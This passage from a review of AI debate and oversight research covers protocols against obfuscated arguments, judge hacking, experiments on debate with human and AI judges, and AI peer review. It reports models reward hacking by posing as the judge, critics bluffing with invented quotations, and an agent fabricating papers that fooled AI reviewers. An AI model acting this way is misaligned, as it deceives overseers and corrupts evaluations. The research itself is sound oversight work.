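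Suppose the defender says that 66 of 99 studies support a claim, but most of the 99 do not. At least 17 of the 66 must then be wrong, so picking one of them at random finds a wrong one at least about 26% of the time. If the defender says that 50 of 99 support the claim, one wrong study could be enough to overturn it, and the challenger would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so the protocol rejects that argument without checking any studies.

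Each further level lowers the chance of catching a false claim. With a limit of ρ = 4 and three levels, one run has at least a (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching it. If the organiser repeats the debate 300 times, the chance that at least one run catches it is more than 99%. Each run needs at most one human ruling, so 300 runs need at most 300, whereas checking every end point of a tree with 99 subclaims per claim would take 99³ = 970,299 rulings.

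Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for each individual question, and honest play is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. In theory, that should also make training easier.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can consult but not look inside. Finding the flaw then takes on the order of ρᵈ queries. If a claim depends on all ten of its subclaims, and this repeats for four levels, ρ is 10 and the search takes about 10⁴ = 10,000 queries, as many as there are end points. This limit applies to challengers that can't tell where the flaw is without asking. A challenger that recognises the flaw, as in the pneumonia example, could still go straight to it under the original rules.

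A correct paper with many necessary steps would lose under this protocol. An organiser would have to decide how many such papers it is acceptable to reject.

The protocol also assumes that everyone agrees in advance on a correct rule for combining the subclaims, such as a majority vote. Science often has no such rule, and even a large majority of studies can be wrong if they share a faulty method.

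### Checking without an opponent

Debate needs two models of similar ability, at least one of them willing to tell the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this unrealistic and use one model, the prover, with random checks. One of their protocols works roughly as follows:

1. The prover carries out an agreed procedure and records every question it put to an outside source, such as a human expert or a database, with the answer.
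2. It sends the judge a cryptographic fingerprint of this list, so that it can't change the list later.
3. It gives a short cryptographic proof that the conclusion follows from the answers on the list.
4. The judge asks to see a few random entries and puts those questions to the outside source again.

The guarantee assumes robustness, meaning that the conclusion stays the same even if a small share of the answers is wrong. If a procedure uses 10,000 human answers and can tolerate errors in 5% of them, a false conclusion requires more than 500 wrong answers. Checking 90 random answers then finds at least one of the wrong ones about 99% of the time, and a million answers would need no more checks. The guarantee also assumes that the prover can't break the cryptography, though a slower version works even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

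An assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because other researchers have proved that no single-prover method can work for every procedure that consults an outside source. If the conclusion depends on every answer from that source being right, the judge has to check them all.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistaken answer can overturn isn't worth much. An organiser can make a task more robust by asking several people each question. Chen and colleagues leave open which real tasks are robust enough. A study that counts cells in 10,000 images probably is, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on a small difference. Most papers also contain reasoning that nobody has written as a precise procedure, and the protocol can't check it.

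In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) rely on trust in whoever supplies the answers, rather than on a robust argument or an honest opponent. In their example, a laboratory tests a drug candidate and digitally signs each result, so a judge can confirm where the result came from without repeating the test. Laboratories could plausibly do this for automated measurements, but a signature only shows that a result is genuine, and the laboratory might still have run the wrong experiment.

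### Judges who make predictable mistakes

All these debate protocols end with a human ruling on a small question. If people get the small questions wrong too, a dishonest debater can win without hiding anything.

Random mistakes are manageable because they average out. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of being right about a step, the majority of 101 raters is right about 98% of the time. But if most people share a misconception and each rater has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding more raters makes it wrong even more often.

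Such misconceptions may be common in research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety research involves many "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight.

Exploiting a judge's predictable errors is called judge hacking. A debater can do this without intending to deceive, because training it to win can teach it arguments that appeal to a common misconception. Suppose a judge believes that a statistically non-significant result proves there is no effect. The defender relies on that inference, the challenger correctly says that the experiment was too small, and the judge still rules for the defender. None of the protocols against obfuscation would have helped, because the challenger had already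 found the flaw.

Human judges may also look for the wrong kinds of mistakes. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that AI systems can solve expert-level problems and yet fail in unintuitive ways. A referee's experience of how human colleagues go wrong may therefore be a poor guide to the mistakes AI systems make.

Hilton and Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, say that a protocol should remain safe even though human answers are noisy and, in places, systematically wrong. As a partial remedy, they discuss strengthening debate so that it tolerates errors on a small fraction of questions. They also ask which set of questions this fraction should refer to. This matters because debaters influence which questions the judge gets. If a judge is wrong about only 1% of 10,000 possible questions, a debater that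 has learned which 100 those are can steer towards them.

Scientific judges may well answer most small questions correctly, such as whether two numbers in a log match, but it is much less clear that they stay reliable on the questions a trained debater would choose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether doubly-efficient debate can be extended to a judge who is wrong about some set of questions.

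One proposed reply is to use a diverse jury, whose members have different blind spots. Suppose each of five jurors is wrong on 10% of questions, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong on about 86 of every 10,000 questions, which a debater could still exploit. With 15 jurors, the expected number falls below one.

These figures hold only if the jurors' errors are independent, which choosing diverse jurors is supposed to ensure. Five copies of one AI model would share nearly all their blind spots. Different models may do better, since the two AI judges that Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared often disagreed. Independence is harder to get from scientists in one field because they learn the same methods and often the same mistakes. Jurors from other fields might not share those mistakes but may know too little to follow the dispute. No one knows how much the blind spots of qualified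 scientific jurors overlap.

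## What experiments show about whether debate helps a judge

Researchers have tested debate experimentally because theorems about ideal debaters can't establish whether it helps a real judge. Most experiments run each debate once and count how often the judge picks the right answer. A few also train the debaters on the judge's verdicts, to see whether the judge stays reliable as the debaters get better at winning. Almost all use questions with known answers so that researchers can score the judge.

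### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The early positive results came from reading tests. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters, each paired with a hard comprehension question that had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters, most of them members of New York University's debate team, had read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine.

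In a study by Michael and colleagues, judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never got the decisive passage from a dishonest consultant. Withholding a passage is harder in a debate, because the opponent can quote it. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had neglected important evidence, and in a third, the judge ended the debate before the debaters could respond to the judge's final reasoning.

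When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. As a consultant, GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

The advantage returned with stronger AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used the same kind of story and question. The main debater, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive.

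| Help the judge received | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were. Verdicts became more accurate as persuasiveness increased, because the debaters improved more at arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. More persuasive consultants, however, made verdicts less accurate. These results support the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the judge can confirm that a quotation is real.

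### Why hidden evidence makes debate look better

A judge who hasn't read the story starts at close to 50% accuracy, and almost any relevant passage helps. In a debate, both sides choose passages to show the judge, so some of the improvement comes from the debaters finding evidence rather than from the judge weighing arguments.

Khan and colleagues varied what the debaters could send to the judge. AI judges did worse when the debaters could argue but not quote, and best when the debaters could only quote. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered the judges' accuracy because the arguments gave the wrong side more ways to persuade them.

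Kenton and colleagues then compared tasks with and without a hidden text, using nine sets of questions. On the tasks without one, which included mathematics, coding and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when there was a hidden text, but otherwise made little or no difference. Letting the judge read the hidden text worked better than debate.

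Kenton and colleagues also tested the open formats, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers. In consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the model's choice was right or wrong. In debate, the judge did slightly worse than in consultancy when the model had chosen correctly and much better when it had chosen wrongly. Debate therefore reduced false acceptances but led to a few more false rejections.

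A referee checking an agent's paper is somewhere between these two situations. The referee could open the logs but probably won't read all of them, so a debater can help by pointing to a decisive line the referee hasn't read. The hidden-text results may therefore be more relevant to research than they look, but they depend on quotations the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues warn that without the quotation checker, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and they expect useful debates to rest on evidence such as trusted sources or data.

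### Human judges who already hold a belief

Scientists usually have opinions about claims in their field, whereas people have none about a story they haven't read. Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can change a mistaken belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and supersonic aircraft. About half the participants in each condition began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

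The experiment divided 507 participants among five conditions. Each participant first chose between two statements. In the main debate condition, participants then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and chance could easily produce the nine-point gap between the final figures in groups that small. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. Even after the debate, people were right only slightly more often than if they had guessed at random.

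Confident judges were right more often. Among people who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An organiser could therefore accept confident verdicts and send the others for further checks. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern with their human judges. Dropping verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

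In another condition, Carro and colleagues tested whether people had also corrected the general belief by asking about a different statement on the same topic after the debate. Participants were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% before the debate, but the difference was not significant.

Rahman and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and also divided judges by whether they held mainstream or sceptical beliefs. As Carro and colleagues describe the results, debate outperformed consultancy. Human judges gained less than in the later experiment, but they started from a higher accuracy. AI judges that played people with particular beliefs did better than both human judges and AI judges without a role.

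### AI judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, with much less consistent results. The table shows judges without an assigned belief.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
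| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models had probably learned the facts in training, so a debate gave them little new information and could still mislead them. Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, answered correctly less than half the time after reading arguments by a far more capable model.

To imitate mistaken judges, the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate mostly reinforced the assigned belief. The model's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

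It is hard to tell how well these figures reflect real beliefs. Each judge had instructions to answer from its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the debate gave good reasons, and a model may respond to that conflict by staying in character.

### Juries

Carro and colleagues also provide some of the first evidence on whether juries help, though they call it preliminary.

A majority vote over groups of people's individual verdicts was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving confident members more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest final accuracy of any method tried with people. Discussion did not improve accuracy. People who talked the debate over in small groups were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

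For AI judges, no jury method produced a significant overall gain from debate, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Forcing a panel of three Claude Sonnet 4 copies to agree reduced its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels where two of the three judges had received the true belief. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% because in some of them the mistaken judge talked the other two out of the right answer.

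In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges who held a correct minority view gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those who held an incorrect one corrected it only 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where judges gave up a correct minority view 11.1% of the time and corrected an incorrect one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%.

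This fits the theory that a jury needs independent errors. But each judge in the mixed panels also had a different demographic background to imitate, so the gain may not come from using different models. The experiments also didn't include simple voting with a mixed AI panel, which would have been the most direct test.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions that predict whether debate will help. They compared debate with open consultancy, which has no critic, on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A stronger model acted as both proposer and critic, and a weaker model was the judge.

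They scored the judges by macro-F1, which treats right and wrong solutions as equally important. For each group,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the judge's verdicts for that group that are correct, and R is the share of the group that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Suppose 60.8% of solutions are right and a judge approves everything. Its accuracy is 60.8%, which sounds respectable, but its F1 is 0.756 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

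As Elasky and colleagues reported in May 2026, debate helped in three of the five pairings:

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
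| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns cover the verdicts the judge got right. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, but remained significant.

In the three successful pairings, false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and false rejections hardly changed. A consultant's explanation makes a judge more willing to approve a solution, whether or not it is correct. A critic gives the judge a specific reason to reject a solution, such as an input on which the program fails.

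Elasky and colleagues concluded that two things have to be true for a critic to help:

- **The critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.** In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than a judge who saw only the solution. Every model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone doesn't predict success.
- **The judge treats the criticism as a claim to check.** In the failed pairings, the judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the dispute instead.

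This explanation is plausible but not established, because it rests on only five pairings. The same two pairings failed to meet both conditions, so the experiment can't show whether meeting just one would be enough.

A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. In the successful pairings, removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged, so for someone checking many papers, one good critique may be a better use of money than a long exchange. On code, the researchers also replaced the critic with a second consultant to check whether extra computing explained the gain. The second consultant did not match debate on the larger Qwen pairing.

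#### Following the critic, right or wrong

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics problems. In the June 2026 version of their results, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they report gains over consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task.

Elasky and colleagues also found that judges tended to follow the critic even when it was wrong. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Critics probably make their mistakes on harder questions, which would explain some of the drop. Even so, Elasky and colleagues think the judges largely accepted what the critic said without checking it, although they had been instructed to check for themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the second condition. A judge may do some checking of its own and still defer to the critic.

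One of the new gains also depends on what debate is compared with. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate did not improve the judge's score over seeing the solution alone, and only avoided the harm that the consultant's explanation had done. In the other four combinations with a gain, the judge also scored higher with debate than with only the solution.

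In a comment on the results, another debate researcher objected that macro-F1 could favour debate, since it rewards a judge for giving a more even mix of verdicts. Elasky and colleagues responded by reporting plain accuracy, which rose in all five combinations, by between 2.5 and 10.9 points. The commenter also thought that letting the critic agree makes the set-up an improved grader rather than an adversarial debate. This distinction matters for theory, because Irving and colleagues' argument depends on opponents who gain by exposing each other, but it matters less to an editor who only wants to accept fewer wrong papers.

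### Debate as a training signal

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge scores a model's answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. This can lead to reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of improving its work. Debate began as a training method, so an important test is whether an opponent makes reward hacking harder.

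Early evidence came from the hidden-text setting, where *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became four percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained to win. Training consultants produced no such improvement. The training didn't require telling the models which answers were right.

#### Mathematics with a weaker judge

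Kenton and others at Google DeepMind ran a more demanding test in 2026, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself.

Each training example worked as follows:

1. The model writes a solution, which the critic and the judge can read.
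2. The same model, now acting as critic, writes a short criticism.
3. The judge reads both and rules eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. If a share r of the rulings favours the solution, the solver earns r and the critic earns 1 − r.

The comparison used the same judge without a critic. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one run that trained the model on them to show how well it could do.

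Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. It learned to write comments posing as the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them when training was 30% complete. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver kept the accuracy it otherwise lost. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Keeping accuracy steady is more useful than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

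The researchers had to limit the critic's length to get this result. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that debate training will teach models to exploit the judge unless something restrains the debaters.

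Even with a limit, the critic did not become honest. It had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on defeating them, and late in training it rarely conceded. It found real gaps in the reasoning but also complained about trivial ambiguities in the question.

A further test used a judge that could not reason before ruling and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. With this judge, the critic bluffed, inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the problem. Allowing the solver a rebuttal made this judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy. A rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' result. So a rebuttal may be worth including mainly when the judge is too weak to check a criticism alone.

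The researchers also asked the solver to set out its work in short numbered steps, which should have made it easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training without a critic and then fell faster. They suspect the required format took effort away from the mathematics.

#### Better answers from a worse judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Wells et al., 2026) reports a more troubling result from a similar experiment. The proposer became more accurate at mathematics while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

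A judge who is getting worse can still train a model to get better, because training only needs right answers to receive more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose a hostile critic persuades the judge to reject 70% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. The judge still accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so the proposer's average reward is three times as high for right answers.

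Training results are therefore a poor guide to how well a judge would check a finished paper. The judge in this invented example is useful for training, but it would be useless as a referee because it rejects most of the sound papers it reviews.

It isn't clear why the judge held up so much better in one experiment than in the other. The Google DeepMind researchers point out that Wells and colleagues used a model that could solve most of the problems at the start, and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), perhaps to make the task harder. The experiments also used different models and training methods.

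### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they gave the judge different problems and compared debate with different things.

| Experiment | What the judge lacked | Debate compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The text | A consultant with an assigned answer | Better with human debaters, no difference with GPT-4 |
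| Khan and colleagues | The text | The same, and a judge alone | Much better |
| Kenton and colleagues | The text, or only ability | The same, and a judge alone | Better than a consultant, but better than a judge alone only with a hidden text |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge, or a true belief | The judge's own earlier answer, and a consultant | Better for people, mixed for AI judges |
| Elasky and colleagues | Ability | A model defending its own solution | Better in three of five pairings |
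| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Ability | Training without a critic | Judge reliable for longer |

How much debate appears to help a judge depends a good deal on what it is compared with. Doing better than a consultant who often has to defend a wrong answer is only weak evidence that debate helps. A stricter test compares judges who see a debate with judges who see only the work, and several gains shrink or disappear in that comparison.

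Debaters helped most when they had evidence the judge had not seen, or when the critic was clearly better than the judge at spotting errors. They helped least when an AI judge already knew the answer or was about as good as the critic. A very weak judge may not benefit either, because it can't follow or test the arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is neither too small nor too large. Their human judges don't fit this well, because they presumably knew much less about these topics than Claude Opus 4.5 and still benefited.

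### Research claims without an answer key

The results give some reason to expect that a critic will help a judge assess research papers, particularly when the critic has read long records that the judge has not. The main difficulty is telling whether the critic has helped. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance that the critic is better than the judge, but this requires cases with known answers. An organiser could create such cases by planting errors in sound papers, then compare how many the critic and the judge find. This would only measure skill at finding planted errors, which may be easier to spot than the errors agents make themselves.

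Most of the questions in these experiments were also more clear-cut than research claims. A story either supports an answer or doesn't, and a program either passes its tests or fails. A paper, however, may report a real effect but exaggerate its size, or describe a sound experiment that only loosely supports its conclusion. The Google DeepMind researchers expect judges to find it harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer.

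The debates were also short, often three rounds of about 100 words each. This left a dishonest debater little room to hide a flaw among hundreds of steps, so these experiments provide almost no evidence about obfuscated arguments.

Elasky and colleagues paired critics with judges from the same developer, and usually from the same family of models, so the two may overlook the same errors. If both miss an error and there is no answer key to show that the verdict is wrong, the paper appears to have passed a demanding review.

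## Debate and adversarial review applied to research papers

A research paper has no answer key, is much longer than a typical test question, and can contain errors in many places at once.

A critic can object to something in almost any paper, but a paper with a small sample and an unclear figure can still reach a true conclusion, so the judge has to decide which objections matter. Finding one fault is also much easier than finding all of them. Suppose a paper has five serious faults, and a reviewer has an independent 40% chance of noticing each one. The reviewer finds at least one about 92% of the time, which may be enough to reject the paper. The chance of finding all five is only about 1%, so a revision that follows the review will usually leave some of them in place.

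Without an answer key, researchers have planted flaws in sound papers, fabricated whole papers, or asked authors to rank the reviews.

### A lone reviewer and planted flaws

In the simplest AI review, one model reads the paper and writes a report, and nobody challenges it. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) tested whether such reports change when a paper's reasoning is broken. They describe a paper as a hierarchy, like a claim tree, in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the main findings. A paper is sound only if every link holds.

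They started with 133 papers that major AI and language-technology conferences had accepted. GPT-4o mini extracted each paper's hierarchy, broke one link and edited the text and tables to match. It did this in three ways:

| What changed | Original paper | Flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| A finding | The method beats two groups of rival methods | The method beats all existing models |
| A conclusion | Accuracy rises by 5% | Accuracy rises by 5%, and by 7% in a result that no experiment produced |
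| A result | A model's consistency score is 0.907 | The score is 0.807, but the paper draws the same conclusion |

This gave 391 flawed versions. Because an AI reviewer's report changes somewhat whenever the paper's wording does, the researchers also made 540 harmless versions, for example by switching to British spelling or moving the tables to the end.

The reviewers included GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, two DeepSeek models, the small model Phi-4 and two systems trained on real peer reviews. Another system, TreeReviewer, had several agents discuss different aspects of the paper. Dycke and Gurevych measured how far the review of each edited version differed from that of the original in attention to soundness, share of positive statements and overall score.

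No reviewer reacted significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless edits on any of the three measures. To rank the reviewers, the researchers calculated

z = |A₁ − A₀| / σ₀,

where A₁ is the average change in the review after a flaw, A₀ is the average change after a harmless edit, and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits. Averaged over the three measures, the best reviewer scored 0.126. For comparison, an artificial reviewer, which rephrased an existing review, added a comment on the planted flaw and lowered the score, reached 1.702. The method can therefore detect a reviewer that reliably notices the flaws.

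The artificial reviewer was an easy case, though. It always rephrased the same review of a paper, so its reports probably varied less than real ones. When only the wording or layout of a paper changed, real systems' reviews before and after the change shared 27% to 57% of their points. With that much variation, the experiment could miss a reviewer that noticed flaws only occasionally. The experiment also had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many people would have noticed that 0.807 no longer supported the conclusion.

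Even so, the result is worrying because these flaws are visible in the paper's text. A judge could catch many of them by comparing the changed conclusion with the results below it, without opening a log. In earlier tests by other researchers, GPT-4o mini found around 40% of the errors. Dycke and Gurevych suggest that those errors, such as a mistake in a well-known formula, mostly tested what the model remembered rather than whether it could follow an argument.

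### Fabricated papers that AI reviewers accepted

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had an agent built on GPT-5 write papers without running any experiments. The agent invented and plotted the data, and each paper used one of five tricks or all five. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed each paper, which passed or failed based on the average of their overall scores.

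To set realistic acceptance thresholds, the researchers had the same models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. The strict threshold, a score of 7, came closest to matching the conference's acceptance rate of 31.7%. The lenient threshold, 6.67, was the score above which a real paper had at least a 50% chance of being accepted by the human reviewers.

| The agent's trick | Accepted at the strict threshold | Accepted at the lenient threshold | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
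|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming extraordinary gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Choosing favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Adding elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polishing the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hiding a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The often-quoted figure of 82% is for the most successful trick at the lenient threshold. At the strict threshold, the fabricated papers still did at least as well as real conference submissions, whichever trick the agent used.

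#### Voicing a concern and accepting anyway

Reviewers often raised a concern about integrity and still gave the paper a passing score. No rule tied the score to the comments, so a model could write that the gains looked implausible and then reward the paper for its clarity and apparent importance. o3 gave a passing score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged, depending on the trick.

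For o4-mini, this share was 100% for two of the tricks and for all five together. But o4-mini raised very few concerns, and judging from the published percentages, each of these figures is based on only two to five papers.

Averaging the scores makes the problem worse. If one reviewer suspects fabrication and gives a 5 while the other two give an 8, the average is 7 and the paper passes. Under the weakest-link rule, the reviewer who suspected fabrication could have stopped it. Jiang and colleagues similarly recommend that a conference not accept a flagged paper unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag.

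Such a rule depends on reliable flags, and these models' flags were often unreliable. In a further test with 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the reviewers had to review each paper as usual and also say whether it was fabricated. o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers but also 45% of the real ones, and the other two models flagged none of the fabricated ones. The extra task also raised the share of papers that passed the strict threshold from 28% to 44%. That figure appears to cover both kinds of paper, so some of the increase may have come from real ones.

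The reviewers in *BadScientist* saw only the manuscript. A careful fabrication may contain no contradictions, and then nobody could detect it from the text. Asking for the experiment records would have exposed these papers, because no experiments had been run. The study is good evidence that presentation can sway an AI reviewer, but it gives little indication of how the same reviewer would do with access to the code and logs.

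### Newer reviewers

The models in both experiments are old as of late 2026. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) ran a similar test on four current models, using 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models reviewed each article as published and again with one planted flaw in its methods or statistics. The best model found 60.5% of the flaws and the worst found 17.0%.

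These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier null result, so the apparent progress may not be real. Hamroun counted how often a model detected the flaw, while Dycke and Gurevych measured the average change in the whole review, and the two studies tested different kinds of flaws.

The models were also harsh on the unaltered articles. Of the 800 reviews, 75.6% recommended major revision or rejection, with the share ranging from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another. Some of these recommendations were justified, since published papers have real weaknesses and good journals often ask for major revisions. But an editor learns nothing from the recommendation of a model that objects to every paper. Newer AI reviewers remain easy to sway. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewriting only the abstract can substantially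 raise an AI reviewer's scores.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, reach a much more favourable conclusion. They compared AI reviews with human reviews that were written by well-paid experts and that editors and authors had judged unusually good, and found the AI reviews better "by every measure we could construct". This doesn't contradict Hamroun's result, because human referees also miss many flaws, so an AI review can miss many and still be better than a human one.

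King and Worthington describe other comparisons of human and AI reviews, which had mixed results. Human reports on 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. At a cardiology journal, however, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI models rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

### Authors preferred a single critique to a debate

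Because a lone reviewer misses so much, having several models debate the paper might help. Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, built two tools for this, mad-research and paper-workshop, and expected them to beat a single model. They registered their plan before collecting the data.

Researchers who wrote 44 meta-analyses in economics each received three AI-written reports on their own paper, one from each of the two tools and one from a single pass by a frontier model. The reports shared a template and length, and the researchers didn't know which system had written which. They ranked the reports by usefulness for improving the paper.

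The authors preferred the single pass, ranking it on average 0.66 places above mad-research (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). With three reports to rank, the average rank works out to about 1.6 for the single pass and about 2.2 for each debate tool. Paper-workshop used about thirty times as many tokens as the single pass.

This is good evidence against using these two tools for this purpose, but much weaker evidence against debate before a judge. A judged debate ends in a ruling on whether a claim is correct, whereas these tools produced advice for an author and in that respect are closer to multi-agent discussion. The common length may also have put the tools at a disadvantage, if a long exchange lost its detail when shortened to fit the template.

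The other reason is that the experiment measured what authors found useful rather than how many errors each report identified. An author may prefer a practical suggestion about presentation to a correct objection that would invalidate the paper, and may misjudge which objections are correct. The papers were also finished, so colleagues and referees had probably removed some of the errors that a debate could have exposed. Havranek and Irsova similarly say that whether AI should referee papers is a separate question.

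Replacing the authors with an AI judge would have changed the result. Gemini, the only AI judge whose model family had written none of the reports, would have ranked paper-workshop first. The authors and AI judges disagreed even more about human reviews. Authors who remembered their journal's referee report usually ranked it first and never last, while three AI judges almost always ranked the referee report last. Neither group's rankings can be assumed correct, but a developer who tested paper-workshop only with Gemini would have concluded that debate was worth its cost.

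### Debates before and after an experiment

A debate about a finished paper comes too late to change the experiment. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a research agent that holds debates during its own work, at two of the 23 stages that take an idea to a finished paper.

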